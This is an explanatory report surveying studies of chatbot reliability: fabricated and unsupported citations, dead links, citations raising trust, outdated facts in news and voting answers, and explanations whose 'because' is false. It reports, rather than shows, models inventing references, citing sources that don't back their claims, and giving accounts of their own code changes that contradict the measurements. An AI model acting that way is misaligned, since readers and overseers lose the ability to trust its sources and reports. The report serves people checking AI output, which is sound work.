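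References on obscure subjects are also riskier. Under Naser's strict rule, 27% of references on AI and language processing failed, compared with 50% in structural engineering, which has far less of its literature online. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The intuition that obscure subjects are riskier holds up better for references written from memory than it did for GPT-5.4's lists of facts.

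### Invented references in published papers

Researchers who use chatbots presumably remove some invented references before they publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) estimated how many remain by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They counted the titles they couldn't find anywhere. Typos and missing database entries already produced some of these before chatbots, so they attributed only the increase since then to AI.

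By August 2025, this increase amounted to 1.9% of references on SSRN, a server for social science papers, and 0.2% to 0.4% of those in the other three collections. If the trend continued to December, papers from 2025 contain about 147,000 invented references.

These rates are far below the ones in the tests because most references in a paper don't come from a chatbot and authors catch some of those that do. The rates therefore reveal little about how reliable the models are, but they show that invented references get past people who have good reason to look for them. A great many papers had a few invented references each. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication, 85% of the invented references were still there. Reviewers may not be looking for them, since 77% of the reviewers surveyed by Xu and colleagues didn't check references thoroughly.

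A bad reference is harder to recognise once it is in print. Xu and colleagues found one with the wrong title in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of it. Another, about detecting tampered computer chips, appeared in Google Scholar only because other papers had cited it, and the researchers couldn't find the article itself. A search result is therefore weak evidence that a reference is sound unless it leads to the actual work. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if several papers had cited it, which is one reason their estimate may be too low.

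### Real sources that don't support the claim

A title search can't reveal content-grounding failures. Fan and colleagues designed HALLUHARD partly to measure how common they are. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half little cited and half very well known. After the tested model's first answer, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every message tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

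Outside coding, software takes up to five claims from each answer and fetches the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. Another model then checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. To test this model, two postgraduates assessed just over 120 claims by hand. Its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time for references but only 88% for content, so the content figures are less exact.

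The table gives the results for research questions, with the last column calculated from the published rates. For example, with search on, 29.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed in one way or the other. Subtracting the 7.0% with a bad reference leaves 22.6%, out of the 93.0% of claims whose reference was right.

| Model (early 2026), research questions | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Unsupported, of claims with a correct reference |
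|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no web search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

The last column is the relevant one for a reader who has confirmed that a reference exists. Even with search on, the source failed to support about a quarter of Opus 4.5's claims with real references and about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

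Search made references much more likely to be real, but not always more likely to support the claim. GPT-5.2-thinking cited a real source that didn't support the claim for 47% of its claims without search and 46% with it. Nearly all of its improvement came from citing fewer sources that weren't real. Opus 4.5 improved on both counts, and its share of claims with a real source that didn't support them fell from 45% to 23%.

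Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they chose. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that has only a paper's abstract has to guess the rest.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on a small AI agent that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. When the agent could read 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the sources supported more of its claims. But it got no better at finding the right sources and still cited only about 40% of those it should have, so an agent can report its sources accurately and still miss most of the evidence.

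Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But the reason for the gap probably still applies. A model can copy a title or an address from a search result without reading the work, but it must read the relevant passage to report it correctly.

### Links that don't open

When a chatbot searches the web, its citations are usually links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from eight models with web search and two research agents, all from 2024 or 2025. If a link didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy there meant the page had existed and gone offline. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented.

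Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% of all links met this definition of invented. The second range is approximate, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented once it went offline.

The research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary models, but this doesn't show that research agents in general are less reliable. Nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from one product, Google's agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

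A long list of links isn't a sign of care either. Google's agent gave 113 links per question. In a second test, which used expert-written questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question, of which 8.5% didn't open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2% didn't open. Failure rates also differed by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4% in mathematics and 17% in healthcare.

Simple software can remove most of these failures. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links known to be broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment, but most of those seem to work in an ordinary browser.

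The tool doesn't check whether a page supports the claim. If chatbots adopt tools like this, nearly all their links will open, so readers will learn even less from a link that opens.

### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect readers' trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Of those who saw citations, some got the top Google results for the text of the answer, and the rest got unrelated links taken from other participants' questions.

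Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation worked as well as five. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The software searched for the relevant links only after GPT-4 had written the answer, so the citations increased trust without making the answers more accurate.

In Biswas and Lin's chat logs, by contrast, users questioned answers with web addresses more often than other answers. But Ding and colleagues decided at random who saw citations, so their experiment is better evidence of how citations affect trust.

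Ding and colleagues counted participants as checking a citation when they moved the mouse over its number, which showed the link's address. Participants did this for about 10% of the answers with citations, and they trusted those answers less. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so checking may not be why their trust was lower. Answers with random links that participants checked had an average trust score of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

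Readers can tell from a link's address that it has nothing to do with the question, but they have to open a relevant page to learn that it says something different from the answer. Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that people seldom open the chatbot's links.

### Which check catches which failure

| Check | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link | Catches invented and dead addresses | Misses them |
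| Find the cited work by its title | Catches invented works and many wrong details | Misses them |
| Ask again, or ask other models | Catches many invented works | Unknown |
| Ask a chatbot whether the reference is real | Unreliable | Misses them |
| Read the passage that should support the claim | Catches them | Catches them |

Checking that a cited source exists catches a much smaller share of a chatbot's errors when it searches the web than when it answers from memory. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, this check would have exposed 46% of Opus 4.5's failed claims without search and 24% with search. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the figures are 37% and 12%.

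Asking a model again is a better check on references than it was on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, because a model tends to invent a different reference each time. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real paper 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. When three or more models gave the same title, it was real 96% of the time. But discarding references that appear only once would also remove some real ones, which may be the less famous papers that a researcher most needs help finding.

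Judging a reference by its appearance is harder. Naser trained software to recognise failed references from 27 features of their text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. The software scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the best single feature, the date, scored only 0.62.

Chatbots can be worse than guessing at judging whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with web search on, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The invalid references came from published papers, so authors and probably reviewers had already missed them, but the models also rejected most of the valid ones. Fan and colleagues' AI judge did far better when software fetched the sources and gave it the relevant text. An AI check is more credible if the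 AI has the source's text.

Reading the passage is the only check in the table that reliably catches both failures, although the source itself may be wrong. It is also slow. Fan and colleagues' two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims, partly because they had to understand the papers first, and they still disagreed on 7.5% of the verdicts about content.

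## Recent events and facts that change

In 2023, the students in Choi and colleagues' study distrusted ChatGPT on recent events. That was a sensible rule for a chatbot without web search, but many chatbots now search by default, so the rule needs another look. It also doesn't distinguish between events that have just happened and long-standing facts that have just changed.

### The knowledge cutoff

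A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. If someone asks about a later event while search is off, the model can only decline to answer or guess, as models did with references dated 2025.

A model has probably seen much less about the last few months before its cutoff than about the year before that, because people go on writing about an event for years. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which presents a method for locating cutoffs, notes that the real date is hard to establish. It also describes the risk that a model will base health advice on medical knowledge that has recently gone out of date, which is less obvious than the risk of invented news.

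Search helps only if the model uses it, and in many products the model decides when to search. "Who won yesterday's vote?" obviously needs a search, but "Can I renew my passport by post?" doesn't look like a question about recent events, even though the rules may have changed last month. *LLMLagBench* warns that even models with search may fail to recognise such questions as time-sensitive.

### New events and replaced facts

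Suppose a town opened a swimming pool last week and also raised its parking fine from £50 to £70. A model without search has no information about the pool, but anyone who asks about it probably knows that it is new. The model has learned that the fine is £50, which was right for years, and nothing in its training text contradicts this. The person asking may not know that the fine has changed, so a rule about distrusting the model on recent news wouldn't make them check.

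The wording of an answer doesn't show that it is outdated either. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories. The models could give outdated answers confidently, and methods that used only their output failed to detect the problem. A simple program that read the models' internal activity was better at telling whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. The models had seen no text about the change, so the program may have been picking up which kinds of fact tend to change. Readers can make a similar rough judgement, for example that a country's justice minister is more likely to have changed than its highest mountain.

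When a fact changed before the cutoff, the training text can contain both the old and new versions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on both versions of medical guidelines with multiple-choice questions. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on earlier editions' recommendations as on current ones. So models usually recall the new version better than the old one, and a question about past practice, such as whether a doctor followed the guideline in force ten years ago, may be riskier than one about the present.

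### An old answer that survived its correction

Models do sometimes give an outdated version of a fact. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in February 2026 on 100 multiple-choice questions, each in English and Turkish, with search off wherever the apps allowed it. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong.

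Five of the 23 errors were on one question, which asked for the smallest human chromosome. Biologists numbered the chromosomes roughly from largest to smallest, so the traditional answer is 22, the last number. Sequencing showed about 25 years ago that chromosome 21 is smaller, so a knowledge cutoff doesn't explain the mistake. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues suggest that models may give whichever answer is more common in their training text.

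Another five errors were on a probability question about Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys. A woman whose mother is certainly a carrier has a 1/2 chance of being one too. In the question, she also has three unaffected sons. Each son of a carrier has a 1/2 chance of being unaffected, so the chance of three is 1/8, while a non-carrier would almost certainly have three unaffected sons. The woman's chance of being a carrier is therefore

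(1/2 × 1/8) ÷ (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

The arithmetic is trivial for these models, so they probably went wrong in setting up the calculation.

The researchers conclude that errors cluster in evolving knowledge and multistep probability, but each pattern rests mainly on a single question. The figure of ten of 23 is also a share of errors, not an error rate.

They found that on each of the five questions with two or more errors, all the models' wrong answers were the same option. Two chatbots that agree may therefore be repeating the same outdated fact. But half the answers to the chromosome question were right, so asking a second chatbot would still have exposed the mistake fairly often.

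### News answers in 2025

The largest study of chatbots and news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which usually required web search.

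The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of answers having significant ones, such as missing sources or sources that didn't support the claim. Only 20% had significant accuracy problems, including misquotation. The four products differed much more on sourcing than on accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and the other three in 15% to 24%, while all four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22%.

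Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. People who ask what NATO does or who the pope is may not realize that the answer depends on the date.

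EBU also ranked the questions by how often the answers had significant problems other than sourcing.

| Question (May–June 2025) | Answers with a significant problem other than sourcing |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space? | 16% |
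| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The EBU concludes that chatbots struggle with fast-moving stories, which fits the top two rows. But recency alone doesn't explain the ranking. The question about Orbán is hard because it requires judgement, and the astronauts had come home only about two months before the test.

The earthquake, which happened in March, is the most revealing case. The EBU notes that chatbots struggled with such stories even after the stories had stopped developing. Early reports with lower death tolls were still online, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that chatbots often combine articles published at different times. An answer about a big news event can therefore be out of date long after the facts have settled.

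These products are now old, and their accuracy was already improving slowly. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% in about six months. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study in 2026. The nearest equivalent is Forum AI's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The EBU's 20% counts only significant problems and covers a much wider range of topics, so the higher figure isn't evidence that accuracy has declined since 2025.

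### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Registration deadlines and polling hours can change from one election to the next, even though they look like settled administrative details, and pages about earlier elections stay online.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

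Error rates varied widely among the seven products. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated a third of the time, Copilot's a quarter of the time and ChatGPT's a tenth of the time. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter who judged AI's reliability on voting rules from one chatbot could have badly misjudged another.

Across all the election questions, which also covered candidates' backgrounds, policies and chances of winning, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The 5.1% and 13.9% figures may be based on slightly different standards, so the difference between them is only suggestive. Still, all the questions were about the same upcoming election, and the riskier ones concerned rules, which sound less like news than a candidate's chances do.

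Lack of web search is unlikely to be the main explanation, because answers in the full set contained about ten citations each on average. Refusals don't explain the errors either, though they affected how useful the products were. The products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 14% of the voting questions in English and 32% of the same questions in Spanish.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that a study had found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. This figure is higher than the previous one partly because the study used a broader measure. It counted an answer that left out a required form as a failure, even if every claim in the answer was true.

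Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving a model a regularly updated source. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would use a database run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Some of the October answers may predate that change, so the one-in-three figure may not describe Claude on election day. Few conversations were affected in any case, since elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of US conversations in Anthropic's consumer app during one recent week (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026).

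### When the right page is already there

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that chatbots with search often give outdated answers for reasons other than failing to find the new page, which is the cause people would naturally assume. They gave 13 models 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks, in areas such as sport, finance and politics.

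| Model, high reasoning effort (2026) | Correct, no search | Correct, with search | General questions only, with search | Hardest questions only, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 85.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 79.6% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 71.4% | 25.0% |

Search helped all of these models a lot, but they still failed on many questions. The overall figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because question writers revised the hardest questions until leading models consistently failed. The column for general questions is a better guide to everyday use, though it covers only about 50 questions.

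For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hu and colleagues traced where each failure arose. They checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence, then ran the model again with only the right pages. If it now answered correctly, but failed when the other pages were put back, they blamed the other pages. Most of the trouble came after the search, mainly because conflicting pages led the models astray. (The testers had the same difficulty with their own answer key. Of the mistakes they found in it, 76% were answers that had changed since someone wrote them down.)

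Adding pages about similar but different questions lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy more than adding outdated pages did. The model got 70.8% of the questions right when it had only the correct pages, 64.6% when researchers added outdated ones, and 55.6% when they also added pages about similar questions. For example, a model that simply relies on the newest page would give the wrong answer when asked who has won the Album of the Year award the most times. An old page listed two sound engineers tied at four wins, while a newer one named Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which left out engineers.

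When the researchers swapped the dates on correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. In a test with deliberately unreliable pages, swapping the sources' web addresses lowered it by 23.6 points. An old article republished under a new date could therefore mislead a chatbot, and probably its reader too.

### Recent and older facts with search on

None of these tests compares recent facts with equally hard older ones. The closest is *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which asked models about statutes as they stood before an amendment. When questions involved several provisions, a model with web search did substantially better on recent ones than on older ones, contrary to the students' rule. The paper calls this a recency bias in web search and recommends collections of statutes that keep every dated version. Its other comparisons showed no statistically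 significant difference.

This is one narrow kind of question, and the many pages about current law make old law harder to search for. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. For a chatbot with search off, distrust of answers about recent events is still right, since its training data doesn't cover them. For one that searches by default, recency alone is a poor guide to risk. A question about a new event can be fairly safe if it has one settled answer, while a routine question about a fee, a deadline or an office-holder can bring up an outdated page. Whether the answer could have changed is a better guide, and the quickest check is usually the current page of whoever sets the rule or holds the record.

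## Explanations of how and why things work

Some of the students Choi and colleagues interviewed trusted ChatGPT more when it explained why something was true, and several of Ryser and colleagues' participants didn't check general knowledge. Someone who does both will rarely question a chatbot's explanation of a well-known idea, such as how vaccines work or why the sky is blue. There are good reasons to trust these explanations, but unlike a date or a name, an explanation can contain only true facts and still give a false reason.

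### The case for trusting textbook explanations

Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts errors on facts that are rare in the training text. The reason the sky is blue appears in many textbooks, articles and forum posts, so models should explain ideas like this one well.

Current models can also work out answers that nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right either way. The researchers first thought Astra had failed several more, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has downloadable weights, got only about half right.

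Low scores on other physics tests are misleading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors on six tests and attributed only 19 to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys, or software that didn't recognise a correct answer written in another form.

Both studies graded only final answers. A model is very unlikely to get the right number for an unpublished calculation by luck, so a right answer is good evidence that the method was sound. But an answer to "How does a vaccine work?" has no final number to check, and a model that is good at calculations may still give poor explanations.

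Models score lower on tests that grade the steps. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics and scored each part of the derivation. The models got between 49% and 68% of the problems right. On a second set of problems with changed conditions, four of the five completed more problems when they had tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. The problems and models differ from those in TheoPhysEval, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much worse models are at explaining than at calculating.

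Repetition in the training text makes a chatbot more accurate only when the repeated claim is correct. People also repeat popular mistakes, which may be why some chatbots wrongly named 22 as the smallest human chromosome.

### A false "because" between true facts

A popular explanation of how aeroplane wings work, which physicists call the equal-transit-time theory, is wrong, although most of what it states is true. According to this theory, the top of a wing is more curved than the bottom, so the air going over the top has farther to travel and must move faster to keep up with the air underneath. Faster air has lower pressure, so the higher pressure below pushes the wing up.

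| Statement | True or false? |
|---|---|
| The path over the top of the wing is longer than the path underneath | True of many wings |
| The air moves faster over the top than underneath | True |
| The pressure is lower above the wing than below it | True |
| The difference in pressure pushes the wing up | True |
| The air on top moves faster *because* it has farther to go | False |

The last statement is an *explanatory link*, the "because" that joins two facts in an explanation. This link holds only if two bits of air that separate at the front of the wing meet again at the back. Nothing makes them do so, and on a wing producing lift, the air on top gets to the back first.

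The theory also gives far too little lift. Suppose that the path over the top is 2% longer and that the air underneath moves at 60 metres per second. If both streams took the same time, the air on top would move at 61.2 metres per second. The difference in pressure would be

½ × air density × (top speed² − bottom speed²) = ½ × 1.2 × (61.2² − 60²) ≈ 87 pascals

A small plane that weighs 1,100 kilograms and has 16 square metres of wing needs about 670 pascals to stay up, so this would support only about an eighth of its weight.

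The shape and tilt of a wing turn the air downwards. The wing pushes the air down, and the air pushes the wing up. Low pressure and fast air above the wing are part of this process, but the length of the air's path over the wing doesn't set its speed. The popular explanation, which says it does, can lead to wrong predictions. Someone who believes it would expect a wing with the same curve on both sides to produce no lift, yet many stunt planes have such wings and fly, even upside down.

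People made this mistake long before chatbots existed, and leading models may well avoid it. It is a useful example because the false part is easy to separate from the true parts.

### What a claim-by-claim score misses

Many tests of factual accuracy use software to split an answer into single claims and look each one up. If the software extracts the first four statements about the wing but leaves out the explanatory link (the "because"), the answer scores 100%. If it counts that link as a fifth claim, the answer scores 80%, which is still high for an answer that got the one thing the user asked about wrong.

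Such software has a better chance with a longer answer, which might state outright the false claim that the two streams of air meet at the back of the wing. A checker can look that claim up, whereas a shorter answer leaves it for the reader to assume.

A model can also give the right reason but surround it with false details. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) scored the reason and the details separately. It has 15,000 questions, such as why the North Korean gymnast An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Accepted answers include that she isn't a South Korean citizen and that she was born in 2003, long after he took office in 1979. GPT-4o judged whether a model's answer matched any of the accepted reasons.

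OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave an accepted reason for 68.5% of the questions about well-known subjects and 67.9% of those about obscure ones, apparently without web search. GPT-5.1 did so for 60.5% and 57.1%. Both groups of questions used the same patterns of reasoning, so obscurity seems to explain very little of the failure. The fact that a question is about a famous person would therefore be little reason to trust the answer more.

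The other 32% of o3's answers weren't necessarily wrong. The lists contained only reasons that the question writers had started from or that two annotators had both thought of, so a model could lose a point for giving a good reason that wasn't listed. But Toroghi and colleagues checked the individual facts in the answers that GPT-4o had accepted and found that many of those facts had no support in Wikidata or Wikipedia, so a reader can't assume that the details are right because the reason is.

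These questions also differ from textbook explanations because they combine facts about a particular person with common sense about things like voting and visas. A model that fails on them may still explain photosynthesis well.

### Whether models recognise a real explanation

In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) tested whether models can recognize explanations, separately from whether they know the facts. They collected 3,008 questions from school materials for the last four years of secondary school. Each question gives an assertion and a reason, and the model has to decide whether the reason explains the assertion. In one question, the assertion is that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controls coordination and posture, and the reason is that the medulla, another part, controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.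 In other questions one of the statements is false, for example that a falling object has the least kinetic energy when it reaches the ground.

The researchers tested 21 open models, none with more than 72 billion parameters. The table has four of the larger ones.

| Model (2025 test) | Accepted real explanations | Rejected false links between two true statements | Rejected pairs with a false statement |
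|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 64% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 67% |

Another table in the paper implies 90%, not 94%, for Qwen3-14B, which doesn't change the pattern. All four models were better at rejecting explanations that contained a false fact than those whose facts were true but whose "because" was wrong. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, rejected nearly everything, including 88% of the real explanations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama accepted most of the real explanations, but also about a third of the false ones.

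Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar conclude that models mistake similarity of meaning for explanation. Among the unconnected pairs of true statements, those that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity score of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. But scores within each group typically varied by 0.07 or 0.08, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Similarity may have caused some of the models' errors, but it can't explain all of them.

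The models are also old and small by current standards. Judging someone else's reason is a different task from giving one. Exam writers choose pairs to trick students. A chatbot asked about the cerebellum is unlikely to bring up coughing on its own.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related skill, working out what causes what in a small world with known rules. In one part of the test, a model reads a description of a grid with objects, doors and hazards such as fire and rising water. Some questions are only about what the description contains, such as whether there is a key. Others are about causes and effects, such as which squares will still be passable after the water spreads. The other two parts use chess positions and long records of commands typed into a computer. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

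| Model, reasoning on (2026 test) | Grid: direct observation | Grid: cause and effect | Chess: direct observation | Chess: cause and effect | Commands: direct observation | Commands: cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 26.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 25.2% | 22.7% | 48.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

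In the grid, all three models almost never misread what was there but got about a quarter of the cause-and-effect questions wrong. If this weakness were general, it should also appear in the other two parts. It does for Opus 4.6 in chess, though that model also made many mistakes about the current position. GPT-5.5 made hardly any errors of either kind outside the grid.

Part of the difficulty in the grid came from notices that contradicted what the model could observe. But even accurate notices could raise the error rate. On one level, Opus 4.6 got 42.0% of the questions wrong with a correct notice and 28.4% without it. Turning reasoning on didn't help either, since the model's error rate on cause and effect in the grid was 20.1% with reasoning off and 25.2% with it on. All these questions ask for predictions, though, and a model could predict an outcome correctly but give a false reason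 for it.

Models from later in 2026 still sometimes use a true principle where it doesn't apply. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. While all the pieces are in the air, their centre of mass stays on the original path. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used this fact to work out where the pieces landed. But the pieces can land at different times, and the fact no longer holds once the first one hits the ground. In TheoPhysEval, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional space, unchanged, to a four-dimensional one. The formulas were correct for the problem in the paper, so looking them up wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

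### Explanations of one particular case

Textbooks cover how wings work in general, but not why a particular program runs slowly or why a particular person slept badly on Tuesday. The available evidence may not settle questions about such individual cases.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, try to make programs run faster. The model changed instructions for the compiler, the software that translates code for the processor, and explained why each change should help. Its changes worked 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time.

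In one case, the model changed a program's instructions and predicted that the program would speed up because the processor would fetch data from slower memory less often. The program did speed up, by 1.3% at best, but the rate of these slow fetches stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have been responsible. As with the wing, the explanation was false even though the two facts it linked, the changed instructions and the speedup, were true.

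The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network. Its reasons matched the measurements 90% of the time, but only 60% of its changes helped. Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from what the model could observe. Training measurements show fairly directly what is going wrong, while much of what happens inside a processor is hidden. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two tasks also differ in other ways and a measurement can move in the expected direction by coincidence.

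In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models wrote 14,922 explanations of unusual days in the lives of US college students, such as days with little sleep or low mood. The models had data from the students' phones and other sources, but these data rarely showed why a day was unusual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, including whether it named a cause that the data didn't support.

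When the models had few instructions, Sonnet answered "yes" to the three questions about unsupported causes 30% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset. This was the most common kind of fault. The models almost never put events in the wrong order. They typically described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal.

Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced faults of all kinds by about 40%. Giving them more data helped less reliably, and made no difference in one dataset. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra details, such as a student's deadlines, also give a model more material for a plausible story. Cautious wording didn't solve the problem either, since "this may reflect stress" still suggests a cause for which there is no evidence.

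The 30% to 39% is a rate of unsupported causes, not an error rate. An unsupported cause can still be true, and some of these students probably were stressed. The figure also comes from small models, and when two of the researchers checked 100 explanations by hand, they agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation went beyond the evidence at all.

Larger models make similar mistakes when they work from documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the US and asked questions a reporter might ask. In July and August 2025, 12 of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents.

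A few answers contained invented quotations, but the tools hardly ever made up names or numbers. Most of the errors were about interpretation. For example, the tools described an article as written for a general audience without any indication in the text, and stated a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. In one answer, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as a response to Chinese policy, a motive that didn't appear in the document it cited. This error is both a false explanation and a content-grounding failure. The study covered only 40 answers on one topic, and one person marked the errors, so it is better evidence of what such errors look like than of how common they are.

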